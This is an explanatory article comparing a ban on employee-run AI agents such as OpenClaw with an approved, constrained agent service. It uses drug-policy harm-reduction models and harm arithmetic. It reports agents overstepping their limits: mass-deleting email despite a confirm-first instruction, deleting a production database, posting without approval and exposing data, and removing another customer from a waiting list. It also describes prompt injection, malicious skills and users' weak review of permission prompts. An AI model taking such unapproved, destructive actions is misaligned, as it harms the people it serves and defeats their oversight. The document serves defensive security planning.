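# Harm reduction versus prohibition for employee-run AI agents in organizations

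## Employee-run agents and the choice between banning and approving them

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running commands or sending email, and tools carry them out. Since early 2026, employees have been installing their own agents and connecting them to work accounts, often without asking. Some employers ban these agents, while others offer an agent service that limits what the agent can reach and logs what it does. The choice resembles an older dispute in public health over whether to try to stop people from taking drugs or to make drug use less dangerous for those who continue.

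In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began when one employee signed up for AI Office Suite, a consumer service made by Context.ai. The service's agents built documents and spreadsheets and could also act inside a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee apparently signed up with a Vercel work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's own settings let the employee do this inside its Google Workspace, the suite that holds a company's email, files and calendars. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. An intruder broke into Context.ai's servers in March and likely took OAuth tokens, the stored keys that let an application into an account without a password. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, moved from there into the employee's Vercel account and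 then into internal systems, and decrypted stored settings belonging to a limited number of customers. Vercel told those customers to replace their passwords and keys immediately, and did not close the incident until 16 October.

The damage in this episode came from standing access that one employee had granted, not from an agent misbehaving. An employer's usual checks cover the suppliers it buys from, so they missed Context.ai, which was not a supplier. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* attributes this failure to a "definition gap". Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, writes that in most Microsoft 365 setups nothing stops an employee from clicking "Allow" when a new app requests access to mail, calendar and files.

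### How an agent differs from a chatbot

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The program waits for an event, such as a message from its user or a timer going off. It then sends a language model the request and everything relevant to it, including the earlier conversation, stored notes about the user and a list of available tools. If the model's reply contains a call to a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps. For instance, to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet, the agent fetches the forecast with one tool and writes the file with another.

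*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on office computers, distinguishes chatbots, which answer, from agents, which act. An agent acts with its user's privileges, so it can read, send or delete anything the employee can. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot leaks that contract, but one who gives an agent access to their mailbox puts the whole mailbox at risk.

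An agent also keeps running when nobody is watching. Heaton retells a Business Insider story about Shane Mac, a software chief executive who set up an agent to send him a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access and told it to report only to him, in a private chat group named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in a company Slack channel named "Exec-team". It could reach the company's Slack because Mac had given a different agent access and his agents shared their connections.

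Agents also leave behind scripts, scheduled automations, and MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent access to a tool or data source through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Canale and Soulis count these as unapproved software in their own right. Some of these programs call a language model and could create more of them, though Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often that happens. Even if it is rare, an employer who removes an agent from a laptop does not remove the scripts the agent has already scheduled.

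Unapproved agents are a new form of an older problem, *shadow IT*, which is hardware, software or services that people use for work without the IT department's approval, such as a private file-sharing account. *Shadow AI* is shadow IT that involves AI tools, from chatbots to agents. *Bring your own device* (BYOD) is the use of personal phones and laptops for work, which an employer may well allow. BYOD and shadow AI can overlap on the same device. An employee may be allowed to read work email on a home computer but not to run an agent there, even though the same login works for both.

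The security vendor Sentinel sketches that situation in *OpenClaw the AI agent that outran every security playbook* (2026): an employee sets up a small computer at home, installs an agent with a single command and links it to the corporate Outlook, Slack and GitHub accounts. The employer manages neither the machine nor the network. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* warns that corporate monitoring would have trouble detecting an attacker stealing data through such an agent. Both companies sell security products, but they are not the only sources for this point. Canale and Soulis, who built an open-source detector for office laptops, place unmanaged personal devices outside its scope.

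### OpenClaw

Much of this concern is about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project. It runs on the user's machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Teams. It can work with local files, shell commands, email, calendars and web accounts, and it needs the passwords or keys to whatever it works with. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that other people publish in online marketplaces.

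Steinberger released the program in November 2025 as WhatsApp Relay and then called it Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in late January 2026, after the AI company Anthropic objected that "Clawdbot" sounded too much like its own Claude, and OpenClaw three days later. In the OpenClaw announcement, he reported more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and two million visitors in one week. By May, Pirch and colleagues put the count above 360,000 stars, the sixth-highest on the site. A star is a kind of bookmark, so these figures track interest better than installations, and they don't show how many people connected the program to a work account. In *The risks of the AI agent your employees may already be using*, the CHRO Association told human-resources executives that employees were "likely" doing so without the knowledge of IT or HR, which is a reasonable guess. Researchers soon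 found serious security flaws in OpenClaw, and several companies and the Chinese government restricted it.

### Prohibition and harm reduction

Prohibition requires people to stop a behaviour, while harm reduction aims to lower the damage it does without requiring them to stop.

The term "harm reduction" comes from drug policy. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* traces the approach back at least to the clinics that supplied narcotics to dependent patients in the early 1900s, but it took shape in the 1980s. Drucker and Crofts (2017), in *Are we anywhere near there yet?*, name AIDS as the principal reason. People who injected drugs were passing HIV to one another through shared needles, and a growing number of governments concluded that the virus was a greater danger than the drugs. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom acted first and the United States followed, according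 to *Harm reduction workforce, behavioral health, and service delivery in the USA*. A needle exchange, for example, hands out sterile syringes so that clients who go on injecting have less risk of infection.

The International Harm Reduction Association (IHRA, 2010) defined harm reduction as an approach that aims primarily to reduce the adverse consequences of drug use "without necessarily reducing drug consumption". Consumption may fall as well, but the policy can succeed even if it doesn't. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) applies the idea to drinking. One of its examples is a bar glass that breaks into fine particles instead of sharp pieces, so that fewer people get cut even though the glass does nothing to prevent drinking or fighting.

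Organizations can reduce the harm from employee-run agents by putting technical limits on them. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* recommends controls that make an agent wait for explicit confirmation before it sends external email, deletes data or changes a production system. Employees can keep using their agents, but a person has to approve some of the actions that could do the most damage.

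### The range of policies

An employer has several options between forbidding agents outright and allowing them all, and these options differ in how much agent use the employer can expect to see.

| Policy | What it means for employees | What the organization can see |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | No rule either way; each person decides | Whatever it happens to come across |
| Paper ban | A written prohibition with no technical means of enforcing it | Little, since users have a reason to keep quiet |
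| Enforced ban | A prohibition backed by blocking, detection or penalties | Some attempts on company machines and networks; little on personal devices |
| Time-limited pilot | A chosen group may use an agent for a set period | Use within the group |
| Approved channel | Staff may use an agent service that has limits on access and actions | Use of the service, through its logs; not use outside it |
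| Amnesty for declared use | People who report the agents they already run escape punishment | Whatever people choose to declare |
| Open permission | Staff may run any agent they like | Patchy records, though nobody has a reason to hide |

Employers can combine these policies. An approved channel usually comes with a ban on everything outside it, and the law firm Steptoe advises companies to consider both explicit rules against the shadow use of AI tools and approved use cases with training. So the practical question is often whether a ban works better with or without a permitted alternative. An amnesty leaves more undecided than the other policies, because the employer must still choose what to do with the agents that employees declare.

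OpenAI seems to let employees use agents with few restrictions, at least for one kind of use. In a remark quoted by Willison (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, said that many people there connect ChatGPT to Slack. He added that colleagues dislike it when someone else's ChatGPT contacts them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the person asked. No security control addresses this drawback of agents.

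A firm's written rules and technical settings can also conflict. If its handbook forbids agents but its Microsoft or Google settings let any employee connect one, the ban exists only on paper, even if its managers believe otherwise.

### The short case for each side

The argument for a ban starts with the damage a single accident can do. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* relays an account by the founder of PocketOS, a software company, that a coding agent deleted its production database. A cloud provider then allegedly deleted the backups too. In February 2026 OpenClaw mass-deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the long task filled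 the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the program compressed the conversation and lost her instruction. She could not stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to the computer.

An employer's approval would not have prevented either accident. The Information reported that an engineer at Meta used one of the company's in-house agents to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without approval, and the incident exposed sensitive company and user data to employees not authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". If approved agents also fail, and approval brings in cautious staff who would never have installed one themselves, an approved channel could produce more accidents in total even while it makes each user safer. Needle exchanges have long faced a related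 objection, that they condone drug use.

Supporters of an approved channel reply that employees keep using agents under a ban, but out of sight. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports a survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employer had banned. Forrester expects the same of enthusiasts, who "will experiment no matter what you say", and advises companies to give them a safe way to do it. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to inform users and never block them, arguing that blocking without visibility pushes people toward channels that are harder to see. They do not test whether this effect, called displacement, occurs. The survey covers AI tools in general, not just agents, and does not show how many more people would have used the tools without a ban.

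Both arguments can be true. A ban can stop some employees from using agents while leading others to hide their use, and an approved channel can make agents safer while leading more employees to use them. The two sides disagree about how large each effect is.

### Use, harm and visibility

We can compare the policies on three outcomes. *Use* is how many employees run agents and how much they run them. *Harm* is the damage that results, and total harm equals the amount of use times the average harm per unit of use. *Visibility* is the share of use that the organization knows about.

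A policy can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose 100 employees of a hypothetical firm run unapproved agents, each causing an average of one unit of harm a year, and the IT department knows about 30 of them. The firm issues a paper ban. Forty employees stop using agents, the other 60 hide theirs, and IT now knows about only three. Use has fallen by 40 percent, and visibility has fallen from 30 percent to 5 percent. If the remaining users otherwise behave as before, total harm drops from 100 units to 60. But if they move their agents to home computers, where a mistake or theft goes unnoticed for longer, average harm per user might double, and total harm would rise to 120.

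Now suppose the firm opens an approved channel instead. It attracts 240 users, while ten people use their own agents outside it, so visibility is at least 96 percent. If the limits on the service cut average harm to 0.3 units per user, total harm is 82 units, which is better than where the firm started but worse than the ban at its most successful. If the limits only halve average harm, the total is 130 units, which is worse than where the firm started, despite the high visibility.

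Visibility matters only because an organization has to find a tool before it can remove it, replace it or take over its management, and because an unseen theft can continue for months. Changes in visibility also distort the evidence on the other two outcomes. A firm that opens an approved channel will probably record more incidents, if only because it had no logs before, while a firm that imposes a ban may see reports fall to zero because employees are afraid to file them. An employer also cannot measure its visibility from its own records, because they leave out the use it does not know about.

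Use differs from the other two because an employer may want more of it. People install agents to work faster, so an employer whose ban works also loses whatever time the agents were saving.

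## How a ban is enforced and how an approved channel is constrained

To enforce a ban on agents, an employer has to change settings on its machines, networks and accounts. Most available controls are older than agents and deal with problems such as malware and leaked documents, so each covers only part of what an agent does.

### The layers of a ban

Enforcement still starts with a written rule, since an employer can hardly punish people for breaking one it never stated. Forrester advises companies to say whether staff may run personal agents with work identities or work data, and to make the default answer very conservative. It also advises explaining how a personal agent differs from an ordinary AI application, because employees may not know.

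Application control decides which programs may start on a company computer. The strict version allows only programs on an approved list, which stops even an agent IT has never heard of. The looser version blocks only programs on a list, which IT has to update whenever a new agent appears or an old one changes its name, as OpenClaw did twice within days. Neither version deals well with home-made scripts, because analysts and developers need programming languages for their work, and a small agent written in one looks much like any other script.

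Many employers also remove administrator rights so that employees cannot install software for the whole machine or turn off its security settings. This limits what an agent can do to the computer, but it does little to protect the employee's email, which an agent can read with the employee's ordinary rights.

A company can also block agents at the network level. Most agents send every step to a language model run by an outside company, so a firewall that refuses connections to those companies stops these agents from working. Forrester also suggests watching for this traffic, especially from machines that have no obvious reason to produce it. The block does not cover a home network or a model running on the employee's own hardware. It also misses AI features inside approved software, because their requests go to a supplier the company already trusts. And a company that pays for a model for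 its developers cannot simply block that model's provider.

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing email and uploads, and blocks anything that matches a pattern, such as a card number or a "confidential" label. It checks only data leaving the company, so it doesn't stop an agent from deleting messages or altering a customer's record. If it runs only on office computers, it also can't detect an outside service reading a mailbox directly from Microsoft's or Google's servers.

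The Vercel breach came through a connection of that last kind. To prevent such connections, an employer has to control accounts as well as machines, by requiring an administrator's approval before any new application connects to company mail or files. It can also accept logins only from computers it manages. These settings reach further than the other layers because they apply even when the agent runs on someone's home computer, but they don't protect data that has already left the company's accounts.

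Penalties apply to personal devices too, but only if someone finds out, and fear of punishment makes that less likely. Detection software on office computers can help. Forrester also treats a sudden run of purchase requests for Mac minis as a possible sign that agents are on the way, because enthusiasts like to run their agents on these small desktop computers.

### The parts of an approved channel

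An employer that opens an approved channel assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong, and decides in advance what the agent will be able to reach when it does. Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published detailed instructions in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). They draw on the experience of two other Singapore government agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

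The first component is a separate machine, which keeps the agent away from the employee's own files. TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited to run on standard personal or enterprise* reports that Microsoft's security researchers warned against running OpenClaw on ordinary workstations at all. IMDA recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine. It cautions that a container, a lighter form of isolation, may not be enough by itself, because containers share parts of the underlying system and a program can escape from one.

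The agent also gets its own account. If it logs in as the employee, the company's records don't show which of them acted, and IT cannot block the agent without also blocking the employee. A separate account can still have too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, gives the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

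Credentials, the keys and tokens that give access to other systems, should cover only what the task needs and expire soon after. IMDA also recommends that the agent never hold the real credentials. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a proxy server between the agent and the outside world replaces it with the real credential from a secure store and passes the request on. An intruder who copies the agent's files then gets only placeholders, whereas the intruder at Context.ai likely got working tokens. The proxy can also block connections to addresses the agent doesn't need to contact.

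A list of permitted MCP servers and skills controls what the agent can do. No central authority checks that an MCP tool's name and description match its real effects (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Cisco found that 26 percent of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability (cited in Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*). The security firm Koi counted 341 malicious skills on OpenClaw's main marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Software can help sort tools but cannot yet replace a person who keeps the list. Yan built a classifier that labels tools by their consequences. When he simulated rules forbidding whole categories of action, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in those categories.

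A person has to confirm any irreversible action, such as a payment or a permanent deletion. This requirement may fail if it exists only as text that the language model reads. OpenClaw-style agents keep their security guidance in text files, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override it. Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction that was also only text. IMDA therefore recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system, for example by withholding permission to delete until a person grants it.

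Logs also need to be kept separate from the agent. By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. IMDA wants the logs kept permanently, and wants the logging, the network rules and the off switch placed where the agent cannot change them.

The last two components, an owner and an expiry date, are administrative. Advice published by New Business recommends deciding who is responsible for the agent before it touches real systems, and giving those people the power to intervene. The expiry date forces the owner to decide whether the agent still needs its access. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions nobody reviewed after the first day. Other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool it uses can alter contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal.

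Forrester recommends several of these components for pilots, including a dedicated device or virtual machine and a restricted bot account. It also advises companies to keep pilot agents away from their most valuable systems until they have worked out a proper design, and to ask enthusiasts to help test the limits.

### One inbox under three policies

Suppose a sales representative wants an agent to label each enquiry in her team's shared inbox, look up the sender in the customer database, draft a reply and clear out the spam. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) divides the risks of such agents into four classes, and all four apply here. An email may contain hidden instructions that the agent follows, which is known as *prompt injection*. The agent may misunderstand its task even without an attacker. A skill the agent uses may be malicious. The installation may also have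 an ordinary security hole, such as a control page without a password.

Under an enforced ban, the company blocks the agent from running on her laptop and blocks outside agents from connecting to its mail system. This prevents all four harms, but she still has to sort her inbox by hand. If she moves the work to a private device or account, all four become possible again, and the company has no log of what happened.

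If an organization doesn't enforce its ban, an employee can install OpenClaw on her laptop in an evening, and the agent runs with all of her access rights. Under an approved channel, the agent runs on a separate cloud machine with its own account. It can open only the shared sales inbox, and it can look up one customer at a time but can't export the customer list. It can move spam to a folder but can't delete anything. A person approves each reply before it goes out. The sales manager owns the agent, and its access ends after 90 days unless she renews it.

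| What goes wrong | Unapproved agent on her laptop | Approved channel | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email asks for the customer list | The agent exports the list and sends it from her account | The agent has no right to export, and a person releases outgoing mail | A reviewer approves a reply that contains one customer's details |
| The agent mistakes orders for spam | It deletes them for good | It moves them to a folder, and someone restores them | Customers wait longer for an answer |
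| A skill is malicious | It runs with her rights and can read her saved passwords | The skill is not on the permitted list, and the machine holds no real credentials | A permitted skill turns malicious after an update |
| A stranger reaches the agent's control page | The stranger controls the agent and everything it can open | The machine accepts no outside connections | Someone inside the company misuses the agent |

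Most of the protection in the approved channel comes from limits on the agent's permissions, so it works even when nobody is paying attention. The safety of the outgoing reply, however, depends on the reviewer noticing any problems.

An employer can also overlook an action when deciding which ones need confirmation. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Few people would have thought to list that action as dangerous. A list of permitted actions is safer in this respect than a list of forbidden ones, because any action left off it stays forbidden.

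### Where OpenClaw users see the risk

Reports from OpenClaw users give some support to setting limits before an agent runs. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected Reddit posts and comments from the end of January to late April 2026 and analysed 73,093 in which people described their own experience with the program. A language model labelled each one with what the writer cared about, which part of the agent this concerned, whether the writer got it, and what resulted.

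Writers got what they cared about in 68 percent of the posts that were mainly about whether a task got done, and in 11 percent of those mainly about exposure to risk. The researchers read a sample of the risk posts about what the agent could reach and found people describing access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. That access depended on how they had configured the agent at installation, not on what it did during a particular task. One person was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another complained that the default settings left the agent's control gateway open to anyone who found the machine's address.

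This fits the argument for an approved channel, since an employer that controls the installation also controls the access. But the evidence is thin. The sample for this theme was 20 excerpts, and the researchers defined risk exposure to include harm that writers merely anticipated, which helps explain why many posts describe no damage. Writers also could not report thefts they had not noticed. The posts come from early adopters, and the researchers did not separate work from private use. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the posts do not show that narrower default settings would have prevented an incident.

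The most useful distinction is between three forms of supervision. A *gate* is a limit the user sets once, such as one user's rule that "nothing sends without a human". A *record* is a log to read afterwards. A *request* is a question the agent asks while it works. Gates and records took users little effort, but users resented requests, particularly about steps they had already approved. One man's Mac mini kept prompting him for permission to do what he had just told it to do, and he concluded that he must have set it up wrongly. Another user's approval dialogs never appeared on the machine running the agent, so he had to keep a browser window open and authorize each step by hand.

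### How well confirmation prompts work

Requests also have the worst test record of any part of an approved channel. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Because most of the commands are harmless, that rate alone is weak evidence of how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

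An automatic classifier, which checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. People protecting their own files might do better, but the gap is so large that it would probably remain even if they were much more careful.

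Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent depends partly on time pressure. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that tools should not treat it as a lasting preference.

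People do better with fewer prompts, but still not well. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60 percent of this overreach. The figure rises to about two-thirds if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many people would welcome.

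A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The "never" rules stopped every action they covered, but participants seldom chose them. This is a reason for the employer to set the firm limits rather than leave them to each user.

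The wording of a prompt matters too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The final prompt is a request to send a report to the auditor, an approved recipient. The sales inbox has the same weakness, since a reply to a real customer can contain information the agent picked up elsewhere.

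In one study, 80 people each made 12 decisions about whether to approve requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55 percent of unsafe requests. The rate fell to 32.5 percent when they saw the original instruction and a full log, and to 24.2 percent when the prompt also stated the combined consequence in a sentence. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Approval of harmless requests fell from 92 to 86 percent, and the median decision time doubled to 33 seconds. Twelve decisions per person are too few to show what happens once people tire of reading.

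For the inbox, this evidence favours a few prompts about actions that matter, each stating the action's consequence, backed by an automatic check. It also suggests asking for approval before work starts, since Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans. The sales representative might therefore review the agent's sorting rules once, and afterwards see only replies that contain an attachment or go to a new address. She would still miss some mistakes, so the limits on what the agent can access must not depend on her review.

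### Whether a safe channel is too weak to attract users

An approved channel with all of these limits can still fail if employees find it so restrictive that they keep running their own agents. Some of the official advice could lead to this outcome. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* concludes that OpenClaw can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. The six cybersecurity agencies recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A sales inbox contains customers' names and negotiated prices, so an employer that followed either recommendation strictly could not offer the inbox agent.

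Yet people want help with such work. The analyst who wrote Forrester's advice decided that his private life did not justify giving OpenClaw so much access, but he could see dozens of uses at work, beginning with email. Users in the Reddit study kept giving their agents more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for his. IMDA accepts a trade-off, because a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful. Limits also take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

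However, Ma and colleagues found people who described useful work by agents whose reach they had restricted beforehand. One user who had helped others repair their installations observed that installations last when the owner can explain in a sentence what the agent does. A limit can even make an agent more pleasant to use if it replaces an interruption. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who had built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for human review. Engineers hated approving every step, and the company thought it too dangerous to skip the checks. Once auto mode's classifier became available, Kai shelved his prototype and used the official version for all his coding. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but it shows an engineer giving up a home-made tool because the approved one was more convenient.

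Some limits also burden the employee more than others, which the objection doesn't take into account. A separate account, short-lived credentials, logs and a named owner mean work for IT, but the sales representative would hardly notice them. She would notice if the agent had narrow access or often asked her questions. An employer can therefore be strict about the controls IT handles without making the approved channel much less appealing, and compromise only on access and questions.

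An approved channel still needs some limits on what an agent can reach, because other defences are weak. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one designed for security and one that wraps an existing agent in a protective environment. All four mixed trusted instructions with untrusted content in the text they gave the model, the weakness that prompt injection exploits. IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow jobs rather than one that can do everything. The limits can be loosened with experience. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges.

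The objection is therefore most convincing for an all-purpose assistant, which is appealing because of its broad access, and less convincing for an agent with one job. Nobody in these studies had to choose between an employer's restricted agent and an unrestricted one of their own, so the studies don't show how many people would choose the employer's.

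## Models of total harm under a ban and under an approved channel

Total harm depends on how many people use each kind of agent and how dangerous each kind is, so it matters whether employees would accept a restricted agent. Drug-policy researchers worked out this calculation in the 1990s, and most of it applies to employee-run agents.

### Use times average harm

As a formula, total harm (H) is the amount of use (N) times the average harm per unit of use (h):

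H = N × h

In a 1995 working group report, Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins pointed out that a government can lower total harm by reducing either factor, and that attention had gone mainly to use. Marlatt (1996) quotes the passage in *Harm Reduction*.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun built a framework on this idea in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), and he and Reuter developed it in a 2001 book. The framework divides use into the number of users and the amount each consumes. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, multiply these two quantities together and by the average harm per dose, then add the results across types of harm. Approving agents could raise both the number of users and the amount each uses them. If twice as many employees run agents, and each runs them three times as much, total use (N) is six times as large.

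The two factors can also move in opposite directions. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, describe a period when fewer and fewer Americans reported cocaine use in a national survey, while emergency rooms recorded many more cases involving the drug. Fewer than 4 percent of past-year users had sought emergency help, so harm could rise among a small group of heavy users while many casual users quit.

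### The break-even rule

Suppose that under a ban, N units of use continue, with an average harm of h. An approved channel would multiply use by k and cut average harm by a fraction r. Total harm would then be kN × (1 − r)h. This is less than Nh only if k(1 − r) is less than 1, which means that

r > 1 − 1/k

If approval doubles use, for example, average harm has to fall by more than half.

| Use with an approved channel, relative to use under the ban | Cut in average harm needed to break even |
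|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% |
| 5 times | 80% |
| 10 times | 90% |

The comparison has to start from the use that would continue under the ban. If nearly everyone ignores an unenforced ban, k is close to 1 and even a slightly safer channel reduces total harm. If an enforced ban stops almost all use, k is so large that hardly any channel could be safe enough to do less harm than the ban.

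By the same arithmetic, a ban that stops 40 percent of use still lowers total harm unless the remaining use becomes at least 67 percent more harmful.

In this rule, k and r may depend on each other. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) explains that making a behaviour safer can lead more people to start it, fewer to stop and more former users to return. This is one form of *risk compensation*, which is greater or riskier use of something after it becomes safer. If a 1 percent fall in average harm brings less than a 1 percent rise in use, total harm still falls.

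Theory alone can't determine how strong this response is. The evidence from car safety is reassuring. According to the Institute of Medicine, most research finds that people drive faster in safer cars but that deaths and injuries still fall. The Institute also quotes the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who found no measurable change in behaviour when drivers could hardly notice the safety measure. This favours controls that employees seldom see, such as short-lived credentials. But approval can also increase use by removing the fear of punishment, even if nobody thinks about safety.

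### Switchers, newcomers and holdouts

An approved channel rarely replaces all unapproved use, so total harm is approved use times its average harm, plus unapproved use times its average harm. *Switchers* give up their own agents for the approved one, *newcomers* had no agent before the approved one, and *holdouts* keep using their own.

Let h₁ be the average harm from an approved agent and h₂ the average harm from an unapproved one. Each switcher reduces total harm by h₂ − h₁, each newcomer adds h₁, and holdouts change nothing if they carry on as before. The approved channel therefore lowers total harm when

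newcomers ÷ switchers < (h₂ ÷ h₁) − 1

If an approved agent does one-fifth as much harm as an employee's own agent, total harm rises only when the channel attracts more than four newcomers for each switcher. An employee who adds the approved agent but still uses their own as much as before counts as a newcomer, because the old harm continues.

Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, reach a similar result in a mathematical model of safer substitutes such as e-cigarettes and methadone. Total harm always rises when someone who used neither product takes up the substitute, because the safer product still does some damage. For an existing user, the result depends mainly on how addictive the substitute is and how well it replaces the original. Both products add to a stock of past use, and a larger stock makes both more attractive. If the substitute is mildly addictive, the person uses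 less of the original and total harm falls. If it is moderately addictive, they still use less of the original, but the harm from the substitute outweighs the gain. A highly addictive substitute increases use of the original and can lead people who previously abstained to start using it.

Agents aren't addictive in this sense, but skill might play a similar role. An employee who learns from the company's agent how much work they can delegate may then want a less restricted agent at home. The model can't be used to determine how often this happens; that would take data. Cawley and Dragone also show that use of the original can rise at first even when the person eventually quits. An employer that judges a new channel after a few months might therefore close it too early.

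### An example with 1,000 employees

This example uses invented numbers for two firms with 1,000 employees each. In both firms, an unapproved agent causes $500 of damage a year on average and an approved one causes $100. An approved channel would attract 400 people, and four-fifths of those who run agents under the ban would switch to it. The firms differ only in how many employees ignore the ban, which is 200 in one firm and 40 in the other.

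| | Weak ban | Strong ban |
|---|---|---|
| People running agents under the ban | 200 | 40 |
| Total harm under the ban | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Switchers | 160 | 32 |
| Newcomers | 240 | 368 |
| Holdouts | 40 | 8 |
| Total harm with the channel | $60,000 | $44,000 |
| Cut in average harm needed | 55% | 90% |
| Cut in average harm achieved | 73% | 78% |

The ban is better than the approved channel only for the firm that can enforce it. With these numbers, the two policies tie when 100 employees, a tenth of the staff, would run agents despite the ban. An employer choosing between them therefore needs to estimate how many employees would disobey, which is difficult because those employees have a reason to hide.

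The timing of the decision may matter for the same reason. *When in a drug epidemic should the policy objective switch* models how a drug problem develops and finds that the better policy can change over time. Harm reduction may always have worked for injection drug use in Australia, but it may not have worked in the past for cocaine in the United States, even if it could now. In some circumstances, harm reduction pushes drug use to a lasting high level. Similarly, an employer that approves agents when few employees have tried them will attract mostly newcomers, while one that waits until most staff already use them will attract mostly switchers. But waiting means accepting the damage done in the meantime.

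The example so far counts only harm. Caulkins and Reuter point out that a strict utilitarian would subtract the benefits of drug use from the harm, though most people would leave them out. Most employers would want to count the benefits of agents. In the firm with the strong ban, the channel adds $24,000 of harm and 368 users. Saving about $65 worth of time a year per additional user would offset that harm, before counting the cost of running the service. An employer can therefore reasonably choose a policy that increases total harm, as long as it admits this.

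### Rare disasters and heavy users

An average can mislead if a few people cause most of the harm. MacCoun and Martin write that most drug users take little and a few take a great deal, with harm disproportionately concentrated among the heaviest users. A company's agents could follow the same pattern. If a ban deters 150 people who would have used an agent to tidy their calendars, but not ten engineers whose agents can change the production database, use falls sharply but total harm hardly changes. In that case, the employer should calculate harm separately for groups with different access.

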